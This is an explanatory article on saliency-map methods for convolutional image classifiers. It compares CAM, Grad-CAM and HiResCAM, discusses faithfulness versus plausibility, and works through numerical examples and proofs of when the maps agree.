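# HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and related saliency maps: when a heatmap shows what an image model used

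## What is a saliency map, and what does it mean for one to be faithful?

A saliency map is a heatmap over an input image that scores each location's importance to a model's output. If a neural network labels a photograph "horse" and the map is red over the animal's head and blue over the grass, the map scores the head as more important to that label than the grass. People use these maps because a heatmap is easy to look at, while a network has too many adjustable numbers to read through. The chest radiograph network in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), for example, had 6,963,081.

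Grad-CAM, introduced in 2017, is one of the most popular ways to draw these maps. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) reported that Grad-CAM sometimes highlights places the network did not use. They proposed a similar method, HiResCAM, and proved that it avoids this fault for one family of networks. Their criticism assumes that there is a fact about which places a network used, and that a person can't settle it by checking whether the map looks right. Following one image through a network is the easiest way to see what kind of fact that could be.

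### From image to class score

A computer stores a 224-by-224-pixel color photograph of a horse as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer of a convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters over those grids. A filter is a block of weights, perhaps three positions wide and three high. At each stop, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and, in most designs, replaces a negative total with zero. The totals from one filter form a new grid, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs and low values elsewhere.

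Each filter has its own output channel, and the grid of numbers a channel produces for an image is called a feature map. The next layer runs its filters over the whole stack of feature maps, and so on through dozens of layers. The grids shrink from layer to layer, so the last convolutional layer might produce 512 feature maps of 7 by 7 numbers each. A cell is one position in that grid, across all 512 channels. A channel's activation at a cell is the number it has there.

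The layers between the last feature maps and the output are the head. They turn the 49 cells into one number per class, the class score, also called a logit. (A further step, softmax or sigmoid, squeezes the scores into probabilities.) In the simplest case the head is a single fully connected layer with a separate weight for every cell and channel. This is a linear head, and it computes the score for class $m$ as

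$$s_m = b_m + \sum_{i}\Big(\sum_{f} w_{m,f,i}\,A_{f,i}\Big)$$

where $A_{f,i}$ is the activation of channel $f$ at cell $i$, $w_{m,f,i}$ is its weight, and $b_m$ is a constant that stays the same for every image. The bracket is the contribution of cell $i$: weight times activation, summed over channels. Suppose a cell had only two channels, one with weight 2 and activation 3, the other with weight −1 and activation 4. Its contribution would be 6 − 4 = 2. The score is just the sum of 49 such shares plus the constant, so for a network with this head there is a definite answer to how much each cell added to or took from "horse".

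Many well-known networks, such as ResNets and DenseNets, have a pooled head instead. It averages each feature map to one number (global average pooling) and then applies one fully connected layer, so every location in a channel shares the same weight. Other networks have several fully connected layers in the head with nonlinear steps between them, so the score doesn't split into shares in this simple way.

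### Gradients, and where the map comes from

Most methods in the Grad-CAM family start from the gradient of a class score. The gradient with respect to a number inside the network is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes and the other numbers in the same layer stay fixed. If raising one activation by 0.01 raises the horse score by 0.02, the gradient there is 2. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all activations. If the head is linear, the gradient with respect to an activation is its weight.

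A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a value, not how much that value contributed. An activation of zero with a weight of 5 has a gradient of 5 but contributes nothing. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) saw this difference in a network that played the Atari game Breakout. Their gradient maps were stronger around the ball than on it, because they marked where the ball would have to be for the network's output to change most. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both multiply gradients by activations, but only Grad-CAM averages the gradients first.

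A method can carry the gradient back to the pixels or stop at a late layer. Pixel-level maps have the full resolution of the image, but Draelos and Carin say they resemble white noise, so in practice they fail to distinguish one class from another. Late-layer maps are smoother and differ by class, but they are very small. Software has to enlarge a 7 by 7 map to 224 by 224 to lay it over the image, which spreads each cell over a block roughly 32 pixels wide. Draelos and Carin consider the enlargement acceptable because typical CNNs preserve spatial relationships, so the top left cell draws on the area around the top left of the image. However, the enlarged maps still lack fine detail. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) has maps from a 14 by 14 grid, in which each cell corresponds to a 16 by 16 pixel patch. They pick out the relevant region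 of the hand but cannot resolve the edges of individual fingers.

A cell usually depends on more of the image than the block of pixels beneath it. The region of the input image that can influence a cell is called its receptive field, and it grows with depth. A 3 by 3 filter applied to the output of another 3 by 3 filter depends on 5 by 5 pixels, and after dozens of layers a cell may depend on most of the photograph. Strictly, then, a late-layer map gives the importance of cells. It is usually reasonable to infer that the pixels directly beneath a bright cell were responsible, but this is not guaranteed.

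### Faithful, plausible and on the object

A saliency map is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, whether or not it looks sensible to a person. It is plausible if it matches what a person expects. These uses of the two words come from work on explanations in general. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper about language software, gives an example of how explanations can be plausible without being faithful. Engineers can train a separate text generator on explanations written by people and have it produce a rationale for each of a model's decisions. The rationales may be very convincing, but nothing ties them to how the model reached its decisions. According to the paper, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

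For images, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, sets a demanding standard: an explanation should identify all regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. According to Draelos and Carin, Grad-CAM fails to meet it because it can also highlight regions without that influence. The radiograph study shows how easily a heatmap can fail in the other way, by omitting influential regions. Zech and colleagues trained a CNN to tell which hospital system a radiograph came from, and some of their heatmaps highlight a small metal token that technicians place at the corner of the field of view. They had scaled those heatmaps to show only the most influential regions. In a sample of 100 radiographs from one hospital system, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify that system with at least 95% certainty. A reader who had only the heatmap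 would therefore wrongly conclude that the network needed the token.

Draelos and Carin cite this study for models that predict "pneumonia from metal tokens", but this is a loose description, because the network behind the heatmaps predicted the hospital. The link to pneumonia is indirect. In one hospital system, 34.2% of the radiographs were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% in another, so a network that can recognise the hospital can predict the diagnosis fairly well from that alone.

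Localisation, meaning how well a map covers the object, is another separate property. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) scores it separately from faithfulness, by how well the map matches structures that people have annotated. Localisation is close to plausibility but narrower. For example, a map that highlights only a horse's head looks sensible but covers little of the horse.

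Draelos and Carin separate the properties with two cases. If a model has identified a train by its tracks, a faithful map must highlight the tracks, and if it has identified a boat by the water, the map must highlight the water. Neither map covers the object, so both look like failures of the method to someone who expects to see a train or a boat highlighted. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a real example, in which a winning entry in PASCAL VOC, a public competition in recognising objects in photographs, relied on rails for trains and on water for boats. When Lapuschkin and colleagues gave a classifier of that type a picture of a shipwreck on dry land, it scored strongly against "boat" and predicted "aeroplane".

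*There is More to Attention* (2025) argues that measures of plausibility should take precedence over faithfulness because the maps are for people to interpret, and it scores maps by how well they match human fixation patterns. That standard is fair for a map meant to communicate but poor for an audit, because a program that predicted human gaze without using the model at all could get a perfect score. Some of the disagreement is about what the maps are for, and *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) finds no consensus in the field on this. Even similar questions, such as "why husky?" and "why husky and not Shih-tzu?", may call for different maps.

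You cannot tell whether a map is faithful by looking at it. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, makes this point and adds that the correctness of an explanation does not depend on the correctness of the prediction. When a model makes a mistake, a faithful map shows which parts of the image led to it, and that map may well look absurd.

### The horse and the copyright tag

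The best documented reason to care comes from the same PASCAL VOC photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on the 2007 edition, which has 9,963 images and 20 kinds of object. One was a CNN, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that passes a statistical summary of local edge patterns to a linear classifier. Their average precision on horses was similar, at 81.60% for the CNN and 80.45% for the Fisher vector model. Someone comparing only their test scores would have had no reason to worry about either model.

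The researchers then made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through a model and divides it among the pixels. The CNN's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had such a tag, and the people who built and used the benchmark hadn't noticed for years.

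A bright corner on a heatmap only suggests that the model used that corner, so the researchers tested this by editing the images. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the CNN's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified the picture as a horse. These results are much stronger evidence than the map alone, and they show that the map was right about the Fisher vector model's use of the tag.

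CNNs can use shortcuts too. The CNN in the same study recognised some aeroplanes by the strips of padding that the researchers had added at the border to make each photograph square. For aeroplanes, these strips were mostly plain blue. The researchers missed this shortcut when they inspected the heatmaps by eye, and found it only when they ran a clustering program over the heatmaps for the whole class.

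### Why overlap with the object cannot test an explanation

Researchers have often scored saliency maps by intersection over union (IoU). Someone outlines the object by hand, a threshold turns the heatmap into a region, and the score is the area inside both the outline and the region divided by the area inside either one. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Draelos and Carin hold that nobody should ever use IoU to judge whether an explanation is correct.

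They argue that grading an explanation requires knowing which locations the model used, and a person can't mark those locations. If people understood models well enough to do so, they wouldn't need explanation methods. The outline of the object can stand in for those locations only if the model always uses the object, and a main reason people want explanations is that they suspect models sometimes don't. A low IoU can therefore mean either a bad map or a bad model. Asking volunteers how well a heatmap fits the object doesn't help, because they are then estimating something like IoU by eye.

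In a hypothetical example, the horse's outline fills 12 of the 49 cells. When the model uses the horse, a faithful method highlights 8 cells, 6 of them inside the outline, so the IoU is 6/14, or 0.43. When the model uses the tag, the same method highlights one cell in the corner, outside the outline, and scores 0. A second method ignores the model and highlights 14 cells over the most prominent object in the picture, covering the whole outline. It scores 12/14, or 0.86, for both models. Ranking the methods by IoU would therefore favor the second one, even though its map can't show whether a model used the horse or the tag.

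IoU is appropriate for weakly supervised segmentation, which uses a classifier trained only on whole-image labels to outline objects. The goal there is to cover the object, so practitioners deliberately expand the heatmap beyond the small, distinctive parts that classifiers tend to rely on. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) correctly uses IoU as a measure of plausibility. *EvalAttAI* (2023) treats overlap with a human-drawn region the same way and cautions that plausible maps can misrepresent the features a model relies on.

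When a proof already guarantees that a method is faithful to a given network, Draelos and Carin use IoU to evaluate the model instead of the map. They take high values to mean that the model tends to predict from the object, and low values to mean that it exploits the background or accompanying things. Low values are weaker evidence, because a model that recognises horses by the head alone might light only 2 of the 12 cells inside the horse's outline, for an IoU of 0.17, although it uses nothing except the horse. Lapuschkin and colleagues' measure avoids this problem. It divides the average positive relevance per pixel outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it, so a map confined to the head gets zero and a map confined to a tag outside the box gets a very large value. By this ratio, their Fisher vector model relied on context more than the CNN did.

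All of this requires a method already known to be faithful, and Draelos and Carin maintain that only a proof can establish that. This standard is probably too strict. Proofs exist for a few kinds of head, and researchers have looked for weaker evidence for the rest. A randomisation test checks whether a map changes when random values replace the model's weights or the labels it learned from. A perturbation test checks whether removing or restoring the highlighted pixels changes the output as the map implies, much as cutting out the copyright tag did. Researchers can also build a task in which they know in advance which region the model must use.

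## How do CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM turn gradients into a map?

CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all multiply each activation in a layer's feature maps by a number that depends on the class, then add the products over the channels to get one value per cell. They differ only in the multiplier. CAM uses a weight from the head, Grad-CAM uses an average of gradients, and HiResCAM uses the gradient at that cell. The choice of multiplier makes no difference for some of the most common networks, but it can change the map completely for others.

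### CAM uses the weights of a pooled head

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, proposed class activation mapping, or CAM, for networks with a pooled head. (The conference version appeared in 2016.) With $N$ cells, such a head computes the score for class $m$ as

$$s_m = b_m + \sum_f w_{m,f}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_{f,i}\Big)$$

where $w_{m,f}$ is the one weight that all cells of channel $f$ share. It may look as if the pooling has destroyed all information about location, because only the averages reach the fully connected layer. But the order of addition doesn't affect a sum, so you can add over channels first and over cells afterwards. The sum over channels is the CAM map:

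$$M^{\text{CAM}}_i = \sum_f w_{m,f}\,A_{f,i}$$

The score is then the average of the map's cells, plus the constant. A cell gets a high value for "horse" if it has high activations in channels with large positive weights for "horse". Each class has its own weights, so the same photograph gives a different map for each class. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part of a building, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

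CAM's drawback is that it needs a pooled head. AlexNet and VGGnet, two popular CNNs of the time, had several fully connected layers instead. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with a convolutional layer and a pooled head, then trained the modified networks further on 1.3 million labelled photographs. They reported that this usually lowered accuracy by 1–2%. The drop was larger for AlexNet, where the error rate of the top prediction rose from 42.6% to 51.1%. Adding two more convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%. Even when accuracy doesn't fall, a map from the modified network explains only that network, which may not use the same parts of an image as the original.

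### Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted maps without rebuilding anything. (This paper, too, reached a conference a year later, in 2017.) Their method had to cover networks with several fully connected layers, as well as networks that write captions or answer questions about a picture. CAM needs one weight per channel, which these networks lack, so Selvaraju and colleagues substituted an average gradient. Write $g_{f,i}$ for the gradient of the class score with respect to the activation $A_{f,i}$. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over all cells of a channel,

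$$\alpha_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_{f,i}$$

and then uses that average as the channel's weight:

$$M^{\text{Grad-CAM}}_i = \sum_f \alpha_f\,A_{f,i}$$

In effect, Grad-CAM treats everything after the feature maps as a weighted sum with one weight per channel. It takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and it leaves the network unchanged. VGG-16 therefore kept its original classification error of 30.38%, compared with 33.40% for the version rebuilt for CAM. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around objects, the error was 56.51% with Grad-CAM and 57.20% with CAM. Grad-CAM is popular largely because it located objects about as well as CAM without reducing the network's classification accuracy.

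Draelos and Carin suspect that the averaging step is a carry-over from CAM, where the head itself does the averaging. Averaging is harmless there, but under a linear head each cell has its own weight, and the average discards the differences between them. Within one channel, Grad-CAM can only scale the whole feature map up or down, or flip its sign. If one cell's activation is twice another's, the channel contributes twice as much to the Grad-CAM map at the first cell, no matter how the network weighted the two cells.

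### HiResCAM keeps the gradient of each cell

HiResCAM leaves the average out. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds over the channels:

$$M^{\text{HiResCAM}}_i = \sum_f g_{f,i}\,A_{f,i}$$

HiResCAM is short for High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping. The name is slightly misleading, because a HiResCAM map has exactly as many cells as a Grad-CAM map from the same layer. "High resolution" refers to the gradients, which HiResCAM uses cell by cell. With a linear head, the gradient is the weight, so the value at each cell is the contribution defined earlier, and software can read the weights from the head without a backward pass. The formula also works in three dimensions, so Draelos and Carin could apply it to CT scans.

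Subtracting one formula from the other shows exactly where the maps differ:

$$M^{\text{HiResCAM}}_i - M^{\text{Grad-CAM}}_i = \sum_f \left(g_{f,i} - \alpha_f\right)A_{f,i}$$

The bracketed term is the difference between a cell's gradient and the channel's average gradient. If the gradient is the same at every cell within each channel, this term is zero everywhere and the maps are identical. The more the gradient varies from cell to cell, the more the maps can differ.

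### A worked example with four cells

Take a network whose last convolutional layer produces a single feature map of 2 by 2 cells, followed by a linear head with no constant:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 3\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

The class score is 2×3 + 0×3 + 0×0 − 1×1 = 5. HiResCAM multiplies the two grids cell by cell. Grad-CAM first averages the weights, (2 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0.25, and multiplies every activation by that:

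$$M^{\text{HiResCAM}} = \begin{pmatrix}6 & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \begin{pmatrix}0.75 & 0.75\\ 0 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The HiResCAM values sum to 5, the class score. The Grad-CAM values sum to 1.75, which isn't a quantity the network computed. More seriously, Grad-CAM makes the top right cell, which has a weight of zero, as bright as the top left one. It also highlights the bottom right cell, which lowered the score.

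You can check which map is right by setting activations to zero one at a time. The score falls from 5 to −1 without the top left activation, stays at 5 without the top right one, and rises to 6 without the bottom right one. HiResCAM's values match these changes exactly.

Averaging can also remove evidence from the map. Suppose the bottom right weight is −3 instead of −1. The score is then 6 − 3 = 3, which still favors the class, and all of the support comes from the top left cell. But the average weight is now −0.25, so every value in the Grad-CAM map is negative or zero, and the heatmap is blank after the usual finishing steps.

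A real layer has hundreds of channels, and their errors may partly cancel or add up in the same cell. The example shows that Grad-CAM can be badly wrong with a linear head, but not how often this happens.

### From the grid of values to the heatmap

Software finishes Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps in the same way. It replaces negative values with zero, an operation called a ReLU. It then rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, and enlarges the grid to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of neighboring cells into a smooth surface. Zhou and colleagues' original CAM has no ReLU in its formula. In the worked example, the ReLU and the rescaling give

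$$\text{HiResCAM: }\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{Grad-CAM: }\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 0.33\end{pmatrix}$$

Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because they wanted only the features that count in favor of the class, and thought that negative locations probably belonged to other objects in the picture. When they left the ReLU out, the error in locating objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is a good reason to use the ReLU for finding objects, but it is little evidence that the map is faithful to the model. The ReLU also hides information from anyone auditing a model, because a dark cell may have had no effect or may have counted heavily against the class. In HiResCAM's finished map above, the bottom left cell, which did nothing, and the bottom right cell, which lowered the score by 1, are both zero. Anyone looking for evidence against a class needs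 the grid from before this step.

Rescaling removes the absolute size of the values. If you multiply all the weights in the example by 10, the score rises from 5 to 50 and neither heatmap changes. The brightest cell gets a 1 whether it added a lot to the score or almost nothing, so red patches on two images can represent different amounts of evidence.

### Before a pooled head, the three maps are the same

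Now put a pooled head after the last feature maps. Raising any one activation by 1 raises its channel's average by $1/N$, whichever cell it is in, and the score changes by the channel's weight times that amount. The gradient is therefore

$$g_{f,i} = \frac{w_{m,f}}{N}$$

at every cell. The constant $b_m$ doesn't depend on the activations, so it drops out. Grad-CAM's average of $N$ equal numbers is just that number, so $\alpha_f = w_{m,f}/N$ as well. Putting these into the formulas gives

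$$M^{\text{HiResCAM}}_i = M^{\text{Grad-CAM}}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_f w_{m,f}\,A_{f,i} = \frac{1}{N}\,M^{\text{CAM}}_i$$

Rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 removes the factor $1/N$, so the three heatmaps are identical if all three maps go through the same finishing steps. Selvaraju and colleagues proved this for Grad-CAM and CAM, and Draelos and Carin extended the result to HiResCAM.

For a numerical check, we can keep the activations from the worked example and replace the linear head with a pooled head whose single weight is 4. The average activation is 1.75, so the score is 7. The gradient is 1 at every cell. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both give [[3, 3], [0, 1]], CAM gives [[12, 12], [0, 4]], and all three rescale to [[1, 1], [0, 0.33]]. Grad-CAM produced the same heatmap under the linear head, even though that network used the cells quite differently. The heatmap is correct here because the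 top right cell added as much to the score as the top left one.

Pooled heads are standard in ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, so replacing Grad-CAM with HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer of an ordinary ResNet doesn't change the map. Agreement between the two maps is therefore no reassurance, since both come from the same calculation. For their own experiments, Draelos and Carin removed the pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 and ended each with a single fully connected layer, because otherwise the two methods would have produced the same maps.

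The proof applies to the feature maps that enter the pooling, and it is easy to pick a slightly different layer by accident. In *Explainable Face Presentation Attack Detection via Ensemble-CAM*, Shadman, Murshed and Hussain (2025) trained a DenseNet-161 to tell real faces from fakes such as printed photographs and masks. They averaged the maps from Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and a variant called Grad-CAM++, which would count the same map twice if Grad-CAM and HiResCAM were identical. The three maps hardly differed on two pictures of fake faces, but Shadman and colleagues call them "fully different" on two pictures of real faces.

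The layer may well be the reason. A DenseNet has a normalisation step and a ReLU between its last convolution and the pooling. Just before that ReLU, the gradient is zero wherever the value is negative and $w_{m,f}/N$ elsewhere. Because the ReLU makes the gradient uneven in this way, the two methods can produce different maps. For example, where a channel with a negative weight has a negative value, Grad-CAM multiplies two negative numbers and brightens the cell, even though the ReLU then sets that value to zero. HiResCAM adds nothing there. Maps from earlier layers can differ too, since the convolutions that follow generally make the gradient vary from cell to cell.

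### The near-identical maps in the malware study

Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026) observed this agreement in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* but explained it differently. They converted 17,000 malicious programs from 17 families into images in eight ways and trained MobileNetV2, a small CNN, to name the family. On maps that run from 0 to 1, the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps for the same programs differed by 4×10⁻⁸ on average and 3×10⁻⁷ at most. Bhavikatti and Stamp attributed this to the small size of the last feature maps, 7 by 7, and cited Draelos and Carin for the idea that the methods converge when feature maps are small.

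Draelos and Carin don't make that claim. Their proof depends on the pooling and holds for a grid of any size. The four-cell example also counts against the size explanation, because its maps are very different even though its grid is much smaller than 7 by 7.

The head is a better explanation, though it takes one more step to see why. Bhavikatti and Stamp's model does average each feature map to a single number, but it then has a fully connected layer of 256 units with a ReLU, and after that the output layer. (There is also a dropout step, which has no effect once training is over.) This isn't quite the pooled head of the proof, which has only one fully connected layer. Write $a_f$ for the average of channel $f$. The class score is

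$$s_m = b_m + \sum_{j=1}^{256} v_{m,j}\,\max\Big(0,\; c_j + \sum_f u_{j,f}\,a_f\Big)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the weights of the two layers and $c_j$ is a constant. For a given image, some of the 256 units are above zero and the rest are off. The gradient is

$$g_{f,i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j\ \text{on}} v_{m,j}\,u_{j,f}$$

and nothing on the right depends on the cell $i$. The gradient is uniform over each feature map, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM must give the same map. The same argument works for any differentiable calculation after the pooling, because every cell of a channel reaches the output only through that channel's average. CAM itself drops out of the comparison, since this head has no single weight per channel for it to use.

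Bhavikatti and Stamp computed their maps from the output of the MobileNetV2 base, which goes straight into the pooling, so the proof applies and any difference between the two maps is rounding error. Numbers in the usual 32-bit format are about 6×10⁻⁸ apart just below 1, so the largest difference they found is about five of these steps, and the mean is less than one. Differences this small don't support their conclusion that HiResCAM has marginally finer resolution at the edges of bright regions. Their decision to run the remaining tests on Grad-CAM alone was still sound, because HiResCAM would have given the same results up to rounding.

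They expect the methods to differ more at intermediate layers, where the grids are larger. They are probably right, but that test wouldn't show whether the small grid or the pooling makes the maps agree, because moving to an earlier layer also puts convolutions between the feature maps and the pooling. A cleaner test would keep the 7 by 7 grid and replace the pooling with a linear head. The maps should then still agree if the small grid was the reason, and differ if the pooling was.

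## What does HiResCAM guarantee, and where does the guarantee stop?

Draelos and Carin prove that, in a network with a linear head, the values in a HiResCAM map at the last convolutional layer are the numbers that the network adds up to get the class score. This proof covers less than someone looking at a heatmap might assume.

### The proof for a linear head

Suppose the last convolutional layer has 512 channels of 7 by 7 cells. Software flattens these feature maps into one list of 25,088 activations, and the fully connected layer has one weight per activation for each class. Flattening doesn't lose the positions, because every entry in the list still belongs to a known channel and cell. We can therefore put the weights back on the grid and write the class score as before:

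$$s_m = b_m + \sum_i \sum_f w_{m,f,i}\,A_{f,i}$$

The gradient with respect to an activation is its weight, because all the other terms are constants, so the HiResCAM formula gives

$$M^{\text{HiResCAM}}_i = \sum_f g_{f,i}\,A_{f,i} = \sum_f w_{m,f,i}\,A_{f,i}$$

which is the inner sum of the class score. Adding up the cells gives the outer sum, so

$$\sum_i M^{\text{HiResCAM}}_i = s_m - b_m$$

The same equations imply that setting all activations in any group of cells to zero lowers the score by exactly the total of their HiResCAM values. This works for groups as well as single cells because a linear head has no interactions between cells. Draelos and Carin compare the head to an ordinary regression. The coefficients describe the model in general, while a coefficient times a variable's value gives what that variable added in one case, which is the kind of explanation HiResCAM provides.

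In their experiments, they measured the distance between each map and the locations the network used, for 20 kinds of object and two networks. The mean distance was between 0.63 and 3.03 for Grad-CAM and exactly 0 for HiResCAM. The proof explains the zeros. They aren't independent evidence, since the "locations used" are the contributions, and the contributions are the HiResCAM map itself. The Grad-CAM distances do show that the averaging made a difference for every kind of object.

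### Heads with more than one layer

For a CNN with several fully connected layers, Draelos and Carin claim no guarantee, and they know of no gradient method that offers one for every architecture. Part of the guarantee still holds, though. HiResCAM gives zero to any cell that nothing in the head depends on, because the gradient is zero at all of that cell's activations. Grad-CAM may give such a cell a nonzero value, because the average it uses includes gradients from other cells. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) describes this as a violation of the dummy axiom, the rule that an input with no effect gets no credit. Researchers can test for this violation by building a network that has no access to part of the image.

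The exact split into contributions does not survive. For a small example, take a head that has two cells with one channel each, and computes

$$s = \max(0, A_1) - \max(0, A_1 - A_2)$$

For activations that aren't negative, this score is the smaller of the two. Suppose the first cell responds to a horse's head and the second to its legs, with activations of 3 and 2. The score is 3 − 1 = 2. Changing the first activation slightly doesn't affect the score, so its gradient is 0, while the second has a gradient of 1. The HiResCAM map is therefore (0, 2). The network needed both parts, since setting the head's activation to zero lowers the score from 2 to 0, but a reader could conclude from the map that the network ignored the head.

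The map's values add up to the score in this example, so a correct total doesn't prove that the split is right. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, show that the total is always correct in a ReLU network without constants: the output equals the sum of each input times its gradient. Real networks do have constants. With one hidden layer, written as in the malware example but with a weight for every cell, the total becomes

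$$\sum_i M^{\text{HiResCAM}}_i = s_m - b_m - \sum_{j\ \text{on}} v_{m,j}\,c_j$$

The last sum includes only the hidden units that are on, so it changes from image to image and can't be treated as a fixed offset. Such terms can be large. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that a model trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, classified more than 30% of images correctly using only the part of its output that comes from the constants. That figure is for a whole network, and the effect within a short head may be much smaller.

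Constants can also make a map go completely dark. Srinivas and Fleuret discuss a function that levels off:

$$s = 1 - \max(0, 1 - A)$$

At an activation of 2, the score is 1 and the gradient is 0, so the map is 0. Lowering the activation to 0 also lowers the score to 0, so the cell is responsible for the entire change in the score even though its map value is 0. A zero gradient shows only that small changes in the activation don't affect the score.

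*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* proposes a partial remedy. It averages the gradient along a straight path from a chosen starting point, usually zero, to the actual activations, instead of taking the gradient only at the actual activations. In the levelling-off example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the cell correctly gets 0.5 × 2 = 1. The method doesn't help in the horse example, where the horse's head still gets zero because the first activation is larger than the second all along the path.

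Ideally, a saliency map of a ReLU network would both reflect how sensitive the output is near the given input and account for the whole output. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no map can do both in general, so some compromise is unavoidable. For sensitive applications, Draelos and Carin recommend choosing a network to suit the explanation method, either a pooled head with CAM or a linear head with HiResCAM. This restriction is reasonable where a wrong explanation could do harm, but it doesn't help someone who has to audit an existing network.

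### Evidence that cancels within a cell

Even with a linear head, each value in the map is a sum over channels, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. Suppose a copyright tag and a patch of grass fall in the same cell. One channel responds to the tag and adds 5 to the horse score, while another responds to the grass and subtracts 5. The cell's value is 0, the same as if no channel had responded. If someone edited out the tag and only the tag's channel changed, the score would fall by 5. To find such cases, an auditor has to look at the products of weight and activation before summing them over the channels, or at least sum the positive and negative products separately.

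The ReLU then sets the cells that counted against the class to zero, and the finished map no longer adds up to the score. In the four-cell example, the values sum to 5 before the ReLU, 6 after it and 1 after rescaling. The theorem therefore applies to the grid of values before the ReLU, not to the heatmap most people see. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) likewise suggests treating the map before the ReLU as the actual explanation.

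### Why zero is the point of comparison

A cell's contribution is the amount by which the score would change if the cell's activations fell to zero, so zero is the baseline for comparison. This is a natural choice after a ReLU, because zero means that the filter's pattern was absent or too weak to register. But the class score doesn't require this baseline, as a short derivation with the four-cell network shows.

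Add 1 to every activation, keep the weights, and set the constant to −1:

$$A' = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 4\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad b' = -1$$

The score is 8 + 0 + 0 − 2 − 1 = 5, as before. The two networks agree on every other image too, because the shift always adds 2 + 0 + 0 − 1 = 1 to the weighted sum and the new constant always takes it away. The map, however, changes:

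$$\begin{pmatrix}6 & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}8 & 0\\ 0 & -2\end{pmatrix}$$

Both maps satisfy the theorem. The new values sum to 6, which is the score of 5 minus the constant of −1. The finished heatmaps are the same here only because a single cell is positive. With two positive cells, shifting the activations can reverse their order. For example, weights of 2 and 1 with activations of 1 and 3 give values of 2 and 3. Adding 2 to both activations changes the values to 6 and 5.

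Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, did the same thing to the pixels of handwritten digits. One network received pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other received the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. The researchers adjusted the constants in the first layer to cancel the shift, so the networks had identical weights, outputs and gradients, and therefore identical gradient maps. Maps of the gradient times the input differed, because the black background was 0 in one encoding and the white strokes were 0 in the other. When the researchers instead added a checkered box to every input, the checkered pattern appeared in the gradient-times-input map.

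HiResCAM has the same weakness, but with activations instead of pixels, because it multiplies gradients by activations. The problem is milder in practice because nobody shifts the activations of a finished network, and a ReLU fixes where zero is. However, some networks have no ReLU at that point. Cai notes that the last feature maps of EfficientNet, a family of CNNs, and of the Swin Transformer can contain negative values, and zero has a less clear meaning in those maps.

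A different baseline can be more informative even after a ReLU. Suppose the top left activation in the four-cell network is 3 for every image. Its contribution of 6 is then constant, like $b_m$. Draelos and Carin argue that $b_m$ can be left out of the map because it is the same for all images and so explains nothing about this one. By that reasoning, the 6 should be left out too. Subtracting each activation's average over many images would remove it, and the cells would then sum to the difference between this image's score and the average score. Shifting the activations doesn't change this version of the map either.

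Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no method of this kind is free of such assumptions, and that authors should report the baseline along with the map. For HiResCAM, it would be enough to state that the values compare the image with a grid of zeros.

### A cell is not a patch of pixels

Draelos and Carin say that HiResCAM highlights all locations "within the image" that increase the class score. Their proof is about cells of the feature map, and extending it to the image requires a further assumption.

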